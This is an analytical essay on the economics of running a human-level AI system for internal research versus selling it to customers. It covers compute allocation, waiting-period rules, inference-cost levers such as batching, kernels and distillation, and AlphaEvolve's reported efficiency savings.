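| $200 million | None | None | 2 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| $10 million | 10 | 2.9% | 50 |
| $1 million | 100 | 5.2% | 500 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 5,000 |

At $10 million each, ten instances cost $100 million and save $293 million. The tenth instance only just covers its cost, so adding more would reduce the net saving, even though the ten return an average of almost three dollars for every dollar spent. A developer that went by the average would keep adding instances until it had 43, which would cost almost as much as they saved.

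The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of each additional instance falls. If the value fell with the square root of the number of instances, so that the hundredth saved a tenth as much as the first, a developer with a $10 billion bill could run 100 instances at $10 million each. If it fell with the square of the number, so that the second saved a quarter as much as the first and the third a ninth, the developer should run only three. Developers can't measure how quickly the value falls for human-level AI before they have it, and the rate would differ for each kind of research.

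The number of instances worth running rises in proportion to the developer's bill, as the last column of the table shows, provided that larger developers can save the same percentages. A lower running cost has the same effect. If the instances cut their own running cost from $10 million to $1 million, the developer with the $10 billion bill could profitably run 100 of them instead of 10. The additional 90 would together save another 2.3% of the bill, less than the first 10 saved.

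## Judging whether a developer would keep the system for AI research

An instance that pays for itself in AI research may still earn the developer more elsewhere, by serving paying customers or doing other work, such as designing drugs. Since each extra chip given to a use adds less value than the last, the developer gets the most from scarce chips by dividing them so that one more would add the same value in every use. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

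### How many instances a developer would keep

Suppose outside customers would pay $20 million a year for each instance of the $10 million system, and would take as many as the developer could supply. The developer's computing bill is $10 billion. In the earlier illustration, its first research instance saves $100 million a year, the fifth saves $20 million and the sixth saves $17 million. The developer should therefore keep five instances and sell the rest.

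| What customers pay for one instance | Instances kept for research | Share kept if the developer can run 20 | Share kept if it can run 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| $20 million | 5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| $50 million | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| $100 million | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |

At a price of $20 million per instance, a developer that could run only five would keep them all for research. With chips for 200, it would still keep five and sell the other 195. An outsider might say the first company is hoarding its AI and the second is selling it, although both run the same research programme. At the same price, a developer with a computing bill of $40 billion should keep 20.

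The counter-argument about running cost requires only that the developer keep a few instances for research. Customers could use nearly all of the system's capacity without ending the work on efficiency, although five instances would probably take longer than 200 to lower the cost.

In a May 2026 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described how the company makes this choice. Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mentions daily meetings to divide computation between model development, internal use and customers. According to Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, each team explains what it would do with the chips, and the company compares the expected returns. Rao said that the chips Anthropic's staff use internally could instead serve "billions of dollars of revenue". The company forgoes that money partly because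 internal use helps it find ways to get more from each dollar of computation.

Rao said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. The company therefore doesn't compare returns for every chip. A fixed minimum makes sense if the benefits of research come much later and are too uncertain to compare with this month's sales.

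### Reasons to keep it

One reason to keep the system is to stay ahead of rivals. Drawing on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that AI companies often use new models for research before releasing them. The companies' researchers also know the models well enough to choose tasks that suit them. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, adds that staff with early access learn how to assign work and when to intervene, and keep that experience after competitors get the model. Mink also notes that OpenAI has not published a measure of this advantage.

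Rivals might also be the customers willing to pay most. Another developer with a $10 billion computing bill would value its first AI researcher at the same $100 million, but selling to that developer would give a competitor the same savings. This is a practical problem for Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its chips, compete with it and buy its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

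Research gains can also build on one another. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, a model produces a great deal of output for a program to score. Rao pointed out that cheaper inference therefore makes this training cheaper too. AI researchers also make experiments more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

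(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour, an extra chip for experiments adds about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as much progress as before. The developer then has a reason to move more chips from customers to experiments, in addition to the chips it uses to run the AI researchers.

A developer can also use the system internally without turning it into a product, since its own engineers can tolerate crashes that customers would not. But safety measures add to the cost of internal use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computation as running them, according to Mink. If the same were true of the $10 million instance, and all of its cost were inference, the total would be $12 million.

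### Reasons to sell it

A developer needs income to pay for its chips. Anthropic has almost $70 billion in commitments due within a year. It raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record. The $81 billion would cover about two years of computation at the company's third-quarter rate, or less if spending keeps growing. Anthropic could afford to give up some sales for research, but not most of them.

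Research and sales to customers don't always compete for the same chips. Anthropic has scheduled training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Research that can wait until customer demand is low displaces few sales.

It is less clear how many customers would pay more than $10 million a year for an instance. A drug company whose new medicine will sell $1.2 billion a year gains $100 million in sales for each month it brings the launch forward. If one instance could save a month, $10 million would be cheap. But if a scientist paid $1 million a year could save the same month, the company would hire the scientist. The best customers would be those who can't hire enough suitable people, or who need something people can't offer, such as work around the clock. The system pays in AI research under the same conditions.

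Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI able to automate all research and development would be very valuable, but would be worth more doing ordinary work. They point out that US output per hour of labour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research about as much, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so a developer that wants the largest market should automate ordinary work.

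Erdil and Barnett add three arguments about the research itself:

- Much of the benefit of research goes to other firms, which reduces a company's incentive to use its AI this way.
- The whole job of a researcher takes a broad range of skills. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, the authors judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. AI that can do the whole job could therefore do most other jobs too.
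- AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If the two are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in US manufacturing, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would run out of progress before making software ten times more efficient.

The main weakness of this case is that an expensive system can't yet do ordinary work at a profit, however large the market for that work. But a large market is a reason to make the system cheaper. Suppose the developer could cut the yearly cost of an instance to $50,000 and rent out a million instances at $80,000 each. It would make a profit of $30 billion a year, and reaching that point one month sooner would be worth $2.5 billion, enough to run 250 of the expensive instances for a year. Competition would reduce the profit, since rivals would cut their costs too.

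Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this link between research and later sales in an economic model. An AI developer divides its chips between customers, safety research and capabilities research. Taking chips from capabilities research delays better services for customers. The more those services would improve, the more the delay costs, and above a certain threshold, taking chips from today's customers is cheaper.

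The point about benefits going to other firms is also weaker here. A developer that cuts its computing bill by 0.1% keeps that saving, even if a competitor later copies the method. The argument about breadth of skills is stronger for medicine than for AI, where researchers run their experiments on computers. But it probably holds for office work, which the system could do if it were cheap enough.

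Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments is a more serious challenge, because an improvement of less than tenfold would not close even the tenfold gap between the system and a human AI researcher. But they say they know of no good estimate of the relationship for AI research, and developers keep adding chips for experiments. Some efficiency work, such as rewriting kernels, also needs few of those chips. Overall, Erdil and Barnett give good reasons to doubt that research would become the system's main use, but much weaker reasons to expect a developer to keep no instances for it.

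### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving anyone else access. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. These figures cover products as well as research, so they don't show how much of the work made AI cheaper.

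Outside access began in April and was limited at first. Claude Fast's unofficial guide, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists 12 founding partners and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure, who paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, less than three months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic therefore used its best model for research and, after a short period of staff-only access, sold it too.

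Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a less informative case. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), when only selected users could try it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third overall and cost about half as much per coding-agent task as models of similar ability. A company with too few chips to offer its best model widely might do this, but it doesn't show that Google was using those chips for AI research.

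OpenAI invested heavily in work outside AI research. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

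If every agent ran the whole time, the project took 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's research organisation averages at least $38 per agent-hour at public prices, and at that rate the run would have cost about $33 million. This estimate is rough because agents working on a hard mathematical problem may use far more or fewer tokens per hour. The prize for the problem is $1 million, so OpenAI must have expected other benefits, such as publicity or practice in running thousands of agents together, which could also help its AI research. Still, $33 million would have paid for three of the $10 million instances for a year.

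SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went further and rented chips to a competitor. In its stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's data centres, one of which was also training xAI's next model. If SpaceX had expected more than $15 billion a year from using those chips in its own research, it would have done better to keep them.

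These cases suggest that developers use their best models for research early and heavily, but don't reserve them for it. Nobody outside the companies can check the exact split between research and other uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute computation, and the share of their research budget spent on capital, such as computation, rather than on people. If the first human-level system mainly did research, both measures should show it.

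### Whether cost or safety keeps a model off the market

A model that only its developer can use is not necessarily too expensive to sell, because developers may restrict models for other reasons. Anthropic's public reason for restricting Mythos Preview was safety. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* quotes the company as calling the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could repair those flaws.

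Cost may have mattered too. According to The Information, an unpublished Anthropic blog post that the company made public by accident described Mythos as "very expensive". The AI vendor WaveSpeed reports that Anthropic planned to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

If cost is the only reason to restrict a model, the developer can set a high price and sell to anyone who will pay it. If the model is dangerous, the developer has to choose its customers, whatever they offer, or add safeguards. Anthropic did both. Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking and questions about dangerous biology, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to approved partners. Since Fable 5 is in the same class and launched at 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, cost can't explain why Mythos 5 remained restricted, though it could explain part of the delay before June.

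Governments can also impose restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 after the US government approved it and lifted export controls.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause makes internal research more attractive, because the developer gives up fewer sales by keeping a new model for itself. It can still use the same chips to serve customers with older models, so the research has to be worth more than those sales.

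### How waiting periods would change the choice

The same day, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive also proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding or control.

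During the wait, the developer can still sell the system or use it for safety research. In the example with five research instances, the five together save $228 million a year and would earn $100 million a year from customers. If the developer sells the instances while efficiency work waits, a 14-day delay costs it about $5 million, and a delay of 60 to 90 days costs $21 million to $32 million. These amounts are too small to change the plans of a company that spends $10 billion a year on computation.

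The wait matters more if models go out of date quickly. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 90-day wait leaves about one month for that model to do capabilities research before a better one arrives. For the other three months, the developer has to rely on an older model. That is a modest loss if the older model is nearly as good, but no older model could do the work of the first human-level system.

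The effect on sales depends on whom the rule covers. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish rules that restrict only internal use from rules that also restrict customers. If a rule restricts only internal use, a developer has a reason to sell a new model at once, and a rival could buy access and use it for AI research before the developer may.

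Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, because the waits would total only 84 days even over six generations of models.

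A cap on research computation would slow research overall but could leave room for a few expensive instances, whereas a waiting period stops all the research it covers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a developer cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of its computation to 20%, and customers receive 51%. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on computation, 20% is $8 billion, which would pay for about 177 instances at $45 million for each instance and its experiments.

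Either rule would need to specify whether making AI cheaper counts as making it more capable. Anthropic's 14-day commitment covers research "aimed at" better future models, so, read literally, it would let a new model start cutting its own running cost on the first day. Dean and Larsen would count any computation that improves capabilities at all. Faster inference does so by speeding up reinforcement learning, so their definition would probably cover most work on running cost.

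## Separating hardware limits from software limits on running cost

An instance that works on cheaper inference can change some parts of its own running cost within days, and others only over years. Leaving out human checking, the serving cost of a task is

tokens per task × operations per token ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved) × cost of chip time

A chip's top speed is the maximum number of operations (single multiplications or additions) it can carry out per second. Suppose a task takes 10 million tokens and the model needs 100 billion operations per token, or 10¹⁸ operations in all. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁶ operations per second could finish the task in 100 seconds. If the chip reaches only 1% of that speed, it needs 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At $4 an hour, the task then costs about $11.

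Since the factors multiply, several moderate improvements can produce a large one. If software changes let the $10 million system use a quarter of the tokens, a fifth of the operations per token and half the chip time per operation, it would cost $250,000. Chips that were 2.5 times as fast for the same hourly price would reduce that to $100,000, the cost of an office worker.

### Why memory limits text generation

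A model processes all the input tokens together, then generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored results of processing the earlier text (the KV cache). The arithmetic for a single token takes so little time that the chips mostly wait for data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens, with one read per token, takes at least 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for those tokens takes less than a millisecond.

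The remedy is batching, in which the chips fetch the parameters once and use them for many requests. The chips must still fetch each user's KV cache, and as the batch grows, the arithmetic eventually takes longer than the fetching. Epoch AI finds that with inputs of 8,000 tokens, larger batches stop helping at about 870 users per rack. By its formulas, a token then costs about a sixth of what it costs with 100 users. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit is only 130 users.

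The first human-level instances could therefore be expensive partly because there are so few of them. Five instances that each follow a single line of reasoning can't fill a batch, so each would cost less to run if the developer ran more. An instance that makes hundreds of attempts in parallel would fill its own batch, so running more instances would lower its cost much less.

Long inputs are expensive to process however well the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every 1,000 tokens of output followed 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million. Much of this 40-fold drop comes from processing 16 times as much input. An AI doing research would often need these expensive long inputs, since it would work with long files and experiment logs.

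### What software can change

| Lever | Factor it mainly changes | Where the saving comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | Tokens per task | The model reaches the answer in fewer steps or attempts |
| Smaller model | Operations per token | There are fewer parameters to fetch and multiply |
| Sparser model | Operations per token | Each token uses only part of the model |
| Caching | Operations per token | The chips reuse results for text they have already processed |
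| Lower numerical precision | Chip speed | Shorter numbers take less time to fetch and multiply |
| Batching | Share of speed achieved | One fetch of the parameters serves many requests |
| Speculative decoding | Share of speed achieved | One fetch can yield several tokens |
| Better kernels | Share of speed achieved | The chips spend less time waiting |

The usual way to make a model sparser is a mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) compared open models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, while the error rate of models without experts levelled off at about 40%. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

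Precision can only be lowered so far. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 already runs at four bits per parameter. Going to one bit would only cut the parameter data the chips fetch to a quarter, even if the model still worked, and rounding errors usually damage a model well before that.

Some changes worsen one factor to improve another. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier text. The change is still worthwhile because it greatly reduces the data that the chips have to fetch, a saving that a developer would miss by counting only operations.

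In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold while the model is generating text, but only 1.6- to 2-fold overall, because the method doesn't speed up the processing of input. It helps only when the chips would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from memory. Larger batches use the same idle time, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains from the two methods.

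The gains from different training methods overlap too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small language model, first one by one and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold cut in training computation, but the measured cut from the full set was 7.9-fold. An estimate that reaches a hundredfold saving by multiplying results from separate papers is therefore probably too high.

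### The ceiling on kernel work

A chip's arithmetic or its memory, whichever is slower for a given task, limits how fast it can run. Better kernels can't raise that limit, so the most they can speed up the chip is 1 divided by the share of the attainable speed it already reaches. At 40%, the largest possible gain is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5-fold. Perfect kernels would therefore cut the cost of the $10 million instance to $4 million, which is still four times the cost of a human AI researcher.

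Public tests suggest that the ceiling for serving Kimi is lower than this. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, and found that chips reached about 65% of their top speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. Considered separately, arithmetic could speed up 1.5-fold and data movement 3.3-fold. The 30% figure includes time spent passing data between chips, which better kernels can only partly remove. For requests with 8,000 input tokens, the rack produced about 400,000 tokens a second, compared with 640,000 in theory, so removing every inefficiency would increase output only 1.6-fold. A developer's private software could be closer to the limit or further from it.

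A programmer can raise the ceiling on speed by changing what the chip has to do. For example, a kernel that merges two steps can keep the intermediate result on the chip instead of sending it to memory and back. Such changes don't reduce the number of tokens or parameters the model needs. Nobody knows the minimum for either in AI research, so if very large savings are possible, they would come from reducing these numbers.

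### What new hardware can change

Hardware determines a chip's top speed and most of the hourly cost of using it, which covers the chip, the building and the electricity. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

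A faster chip doesn't always make a given task cheaper. A rack of GB300 chips can do 50% more arithmetic than a rack of the earlier GB200s and holds about 50% more in memory, but it reads from memory at the same speed. A model limited by that speed gains little from the extra arithmetic. It may gain from the extra memory, which can hold more users' caches and so allows larger batches.

Hardware also takes much longer to change than software. According to *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), new chips bring a jump in performance about once a year, while the software that runs models on them improves every day. A developer can install a better kernel within days, but a new chip usually takes several years to go from first design to mass production.

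Manufacturing then limits how many chips a developer can get. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) say the current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI chips, and that slow construction of data centres could add delays. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips in January 2028. Even so, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. More chips let a developer run more instances, but each instance becomes cheaper only if the price of chip time falls.

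AI already helps design chips. Google has used AlphaChip, a system trained by trial and error, to arrange blocks of circuitry in several generations of its own AI chips, although some outside researchers dispute that it does better than conventional design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had included the change in an upcoming chip. Such tools can improve a design or finish it sooner, but they don't shorten the months a factory needs to make the chip or the years needed to build another factory. A human-level system would therefore have to cut its running cost mainly through software in its first year or two.

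### Distillation

Distillation trains a cheaper model to reproduce the output of a more expensive one. It can reduce both the tokens per task and the operations per token, and limits on chip speed don't limit these savings.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, shows how this works. Its neural network proposed moves for a given position. A search then explored about 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's top proposal. Training adjusted the network to produce the better move without a search. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better moves to train on, and this cycle repeated over 29 million games.

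*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated the finished program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. Without search, the network was run only once per move, yet it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 GPUs. A better network design accounts for part of the improvement over those two years.

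Even after distillation, the network on its own was rated 2,130 points below the full program, so it could expect to win about one in 200,000 games against it. To close the affordability gap, however, a cheap model only has to match the first human-level system, whose performance will be fixed by then, as AlphaGo Fan's was.

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, applied similar reasoning to language models, arguing that much of the purpose of a costly reasoning model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 reaches a right answer after many wrong turns, its developer can delete the wrong turns and train the next model on the clean solution, so that it needs fewer tokens. Branwen was surprised that OpenAI sold its most expensive version, o1-pro, instead of using the chips to produce more of this data. The drop from 43 million to 5 million tokens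 on FrontierMath during 2025 fits Branwen's argument, but developers rarely publish enough about their training to confirm the cause.

Producing the data can cost far more than training on it. Suppose an expensive system solves 100,000 problems at $100 each, and each cleaned-up solution is 10,000 tokens long. The data costs $10 million. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on these billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. On hardware that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training costs about $330. If the system produces the solutions during work that already pays for itself, the developer gets the data for almost nothing.

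The main weakness is that research provides fewer and less reliable examples than mathematics or Go. At the earlier estimate of $22,000 for a week-long research task, $10 million buys about 450 finished tasks. Each contains thousands of smaller steps that a model could learn from, but a good result doesn't show which steps were good. Results are also harder to judge than in Go, where the rules determine who won, and a developer that can't tell sound research from research that only looks sound will train the cheaper model on both.

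The cheaper model may also be too small for the job, as Epoch AI warned in its reply to Ord. And some of the saving only moves spending from inference to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold, through distillation or by training a small model for unusually long, takes 10 to 100 times more training computation. At that rate, a hundredfold cut would take 100 to 10,000 times more, if so large a cut is possible. The extra training could still be worth the money for a model that serves millions of customers, since the developer trains it only once.

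### How much of the fall in prices came from software

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of software from the effects of hardware and competition. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of reaching a given score, including the cost of any extra reasoning. They kept only models that were cheaper or better than all earlier ones.

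They then looked at open models separately. Anyone with the chips can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the serving cost. Finally, they divided out the improvement in hardware, which they assumed lowers costs by 30% a year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, all models | Open models only | Software part, after removing hardware | 90% interval for the software part |
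|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.22-fold | 1.54 to 6.75 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.28-fold | 1.36 to 7.89 |

On the science test, software accounts for about 70% of the fall in cost for all models, measured on a logarithmic scale, and hardware for about 20%. On the mathematics test, software accounts for just under half, because prices fell much faster for all models than for open ones. Shrinking profit margins probably explain much of this difference. A third benchmark, on software engineering, had too few models to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

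The interval for the science test is wide, running from a 1.54-fold to a 6.75-fold yearly gain. Over two years, the low end would cut costs by a factor of 2.4 and the high end by a factor of 46. The result also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, even those that were both worse and more expensive than earlier ones, the estimated software gain fell to 0.85-fold, which means a slight rise in cost. Keeping only the best models makes sense for a buyer who can choose, but it leaves just 35 price records for the central estimate.

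Tadepalli thinks this measures the right thing, but imperfectly, because it covers only a few open models over a short period. Combining it with three estimates based on training efficiency gives about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

The correction for hardware may be too small. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains. The newer chips were evidently better suited to running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, by a factor of about 1.8.

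Neither of Li's growth figures measures software progress or cost, since both include the effect of the many chips added during the year. But if chips had improved in the same way in 2024 and 2025, at no extra cost, some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software would be due to hardware. Dividing their 3.22 by the full factor of 1.8 would leave a software gain of only 1.8-fold a year.

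### What prices hide

How fast the cost falls also depends on the task and on how new the ability is. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with declines of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Epoch AI had earlier reported a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark.

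The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A human-level system might therefore become cheaper very quickly at first. However, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, employers pay less, but the system still needs as many chips. Similarly, a company that spends 48 cents on serving per dollar of revenue could halve its prices only once without technical progress.

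Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found that costs fell faster at higher levels of ability. In their science data, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Distillation is one possible reason, because the most capable models have the most reasoning and the most parameters to remove.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models. The price per token for the same model fell about 10% a year, and quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with the results of Roodman and Bye, who looked for the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, because many buyers instead choose a better model and pay for its longer reasoning.

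Benchmarks add their own error because some models may have seen the test questions during training, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is. When Zhu left out the benchmarks most suspected of this, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by a factor of about 1.6. Benchmarks also leave out the cost of checking a model's work, and no benchmark yet covers a researcher's whole job.

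Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that software had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvements they tested each gave less than a twofold gain. Measured on a logarithmic scale, two changes whose benefits grow with the computing budget accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain.

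One change was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Improvements that work equally well at any scale added up to only about a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, or 9% a year by Tadepalli's calculation.

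These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the results for large models are extrapolations. The experiments also concern training, so they don't directly limit savings on inference from caching or shorter reasoning. If the results are right, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't expect training efficiency to keep rising at its historical rate unless they find a new method as important as the Transformer. A developer that already has a very large training budget could use such a method at full scale immediately. Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods had improved far more slowly at small scale, so the benefit would be smaller for the small, cheap models that distillation aims to produce.

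## Checking savings that AI has made in systems already in use

AI systems have already found some savings of this kind in Google's and OpenAI's data centres. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to measure and what to announce. Four questions help to judge how much a reported saving lowers the cost of running AI:

- **What did the company measure?** Speeding up one operation lowers the whole bill only in proportion to that operation's share of it.
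- **What was the baseline?** Improving code that experts have tuned for years is harder than improving a first draft. Both measurements should also use the same chips. Nvidia claims that its new chips cut the cost per token of running models like GPT-5.5 by up to 35 times, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), so a comparison across chip generations could credit AI with a saving that came from hardware.
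- **How much did people contribute?** They may have chosen the problem, written the test that scored the AI's attempts, or reviewed the result.
- **Can the developer repeat it?** Replacing a crude rule with a good one may bring a large saving once and very little the next time.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the best correct versions become the starting points for more changes.

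The saving with the widest reach was in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. It ranks a machine higher if the job would use small and similar shares of its free memory and free processor capacity.

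Google tested the formula in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and finally across all its data centres. According to the technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources compared with the rule that Google was already using. The formula can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it ranks only machines that Borg has already found suitable. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

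A 0.7% saving on a $10 billion bill is worth $70 million a year, seven times the cost of the instance in the worked example. But it would lower that instance's yearly cost by only $70,000, from $10 million to $9.93 million. AI can therefore easily pay for itself in efficiency research without narrowing the affordability gap much.

The second result in use is a faster version of an important kernel for training Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into blocks, and AlphaEvolve improved the rule for choosing their size. To check that the rule worked generally, the researchers tested it on matrix shapes they had kept out of the search. The kernel ran 23% faster than with a rule designed by experts, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding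 it up could have saved.

AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster, for a model that Google runs on GPUs. This is the result most relevant to inference, but the paper gives no figure for its effect on the cost of serving the model. The system compared each change with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

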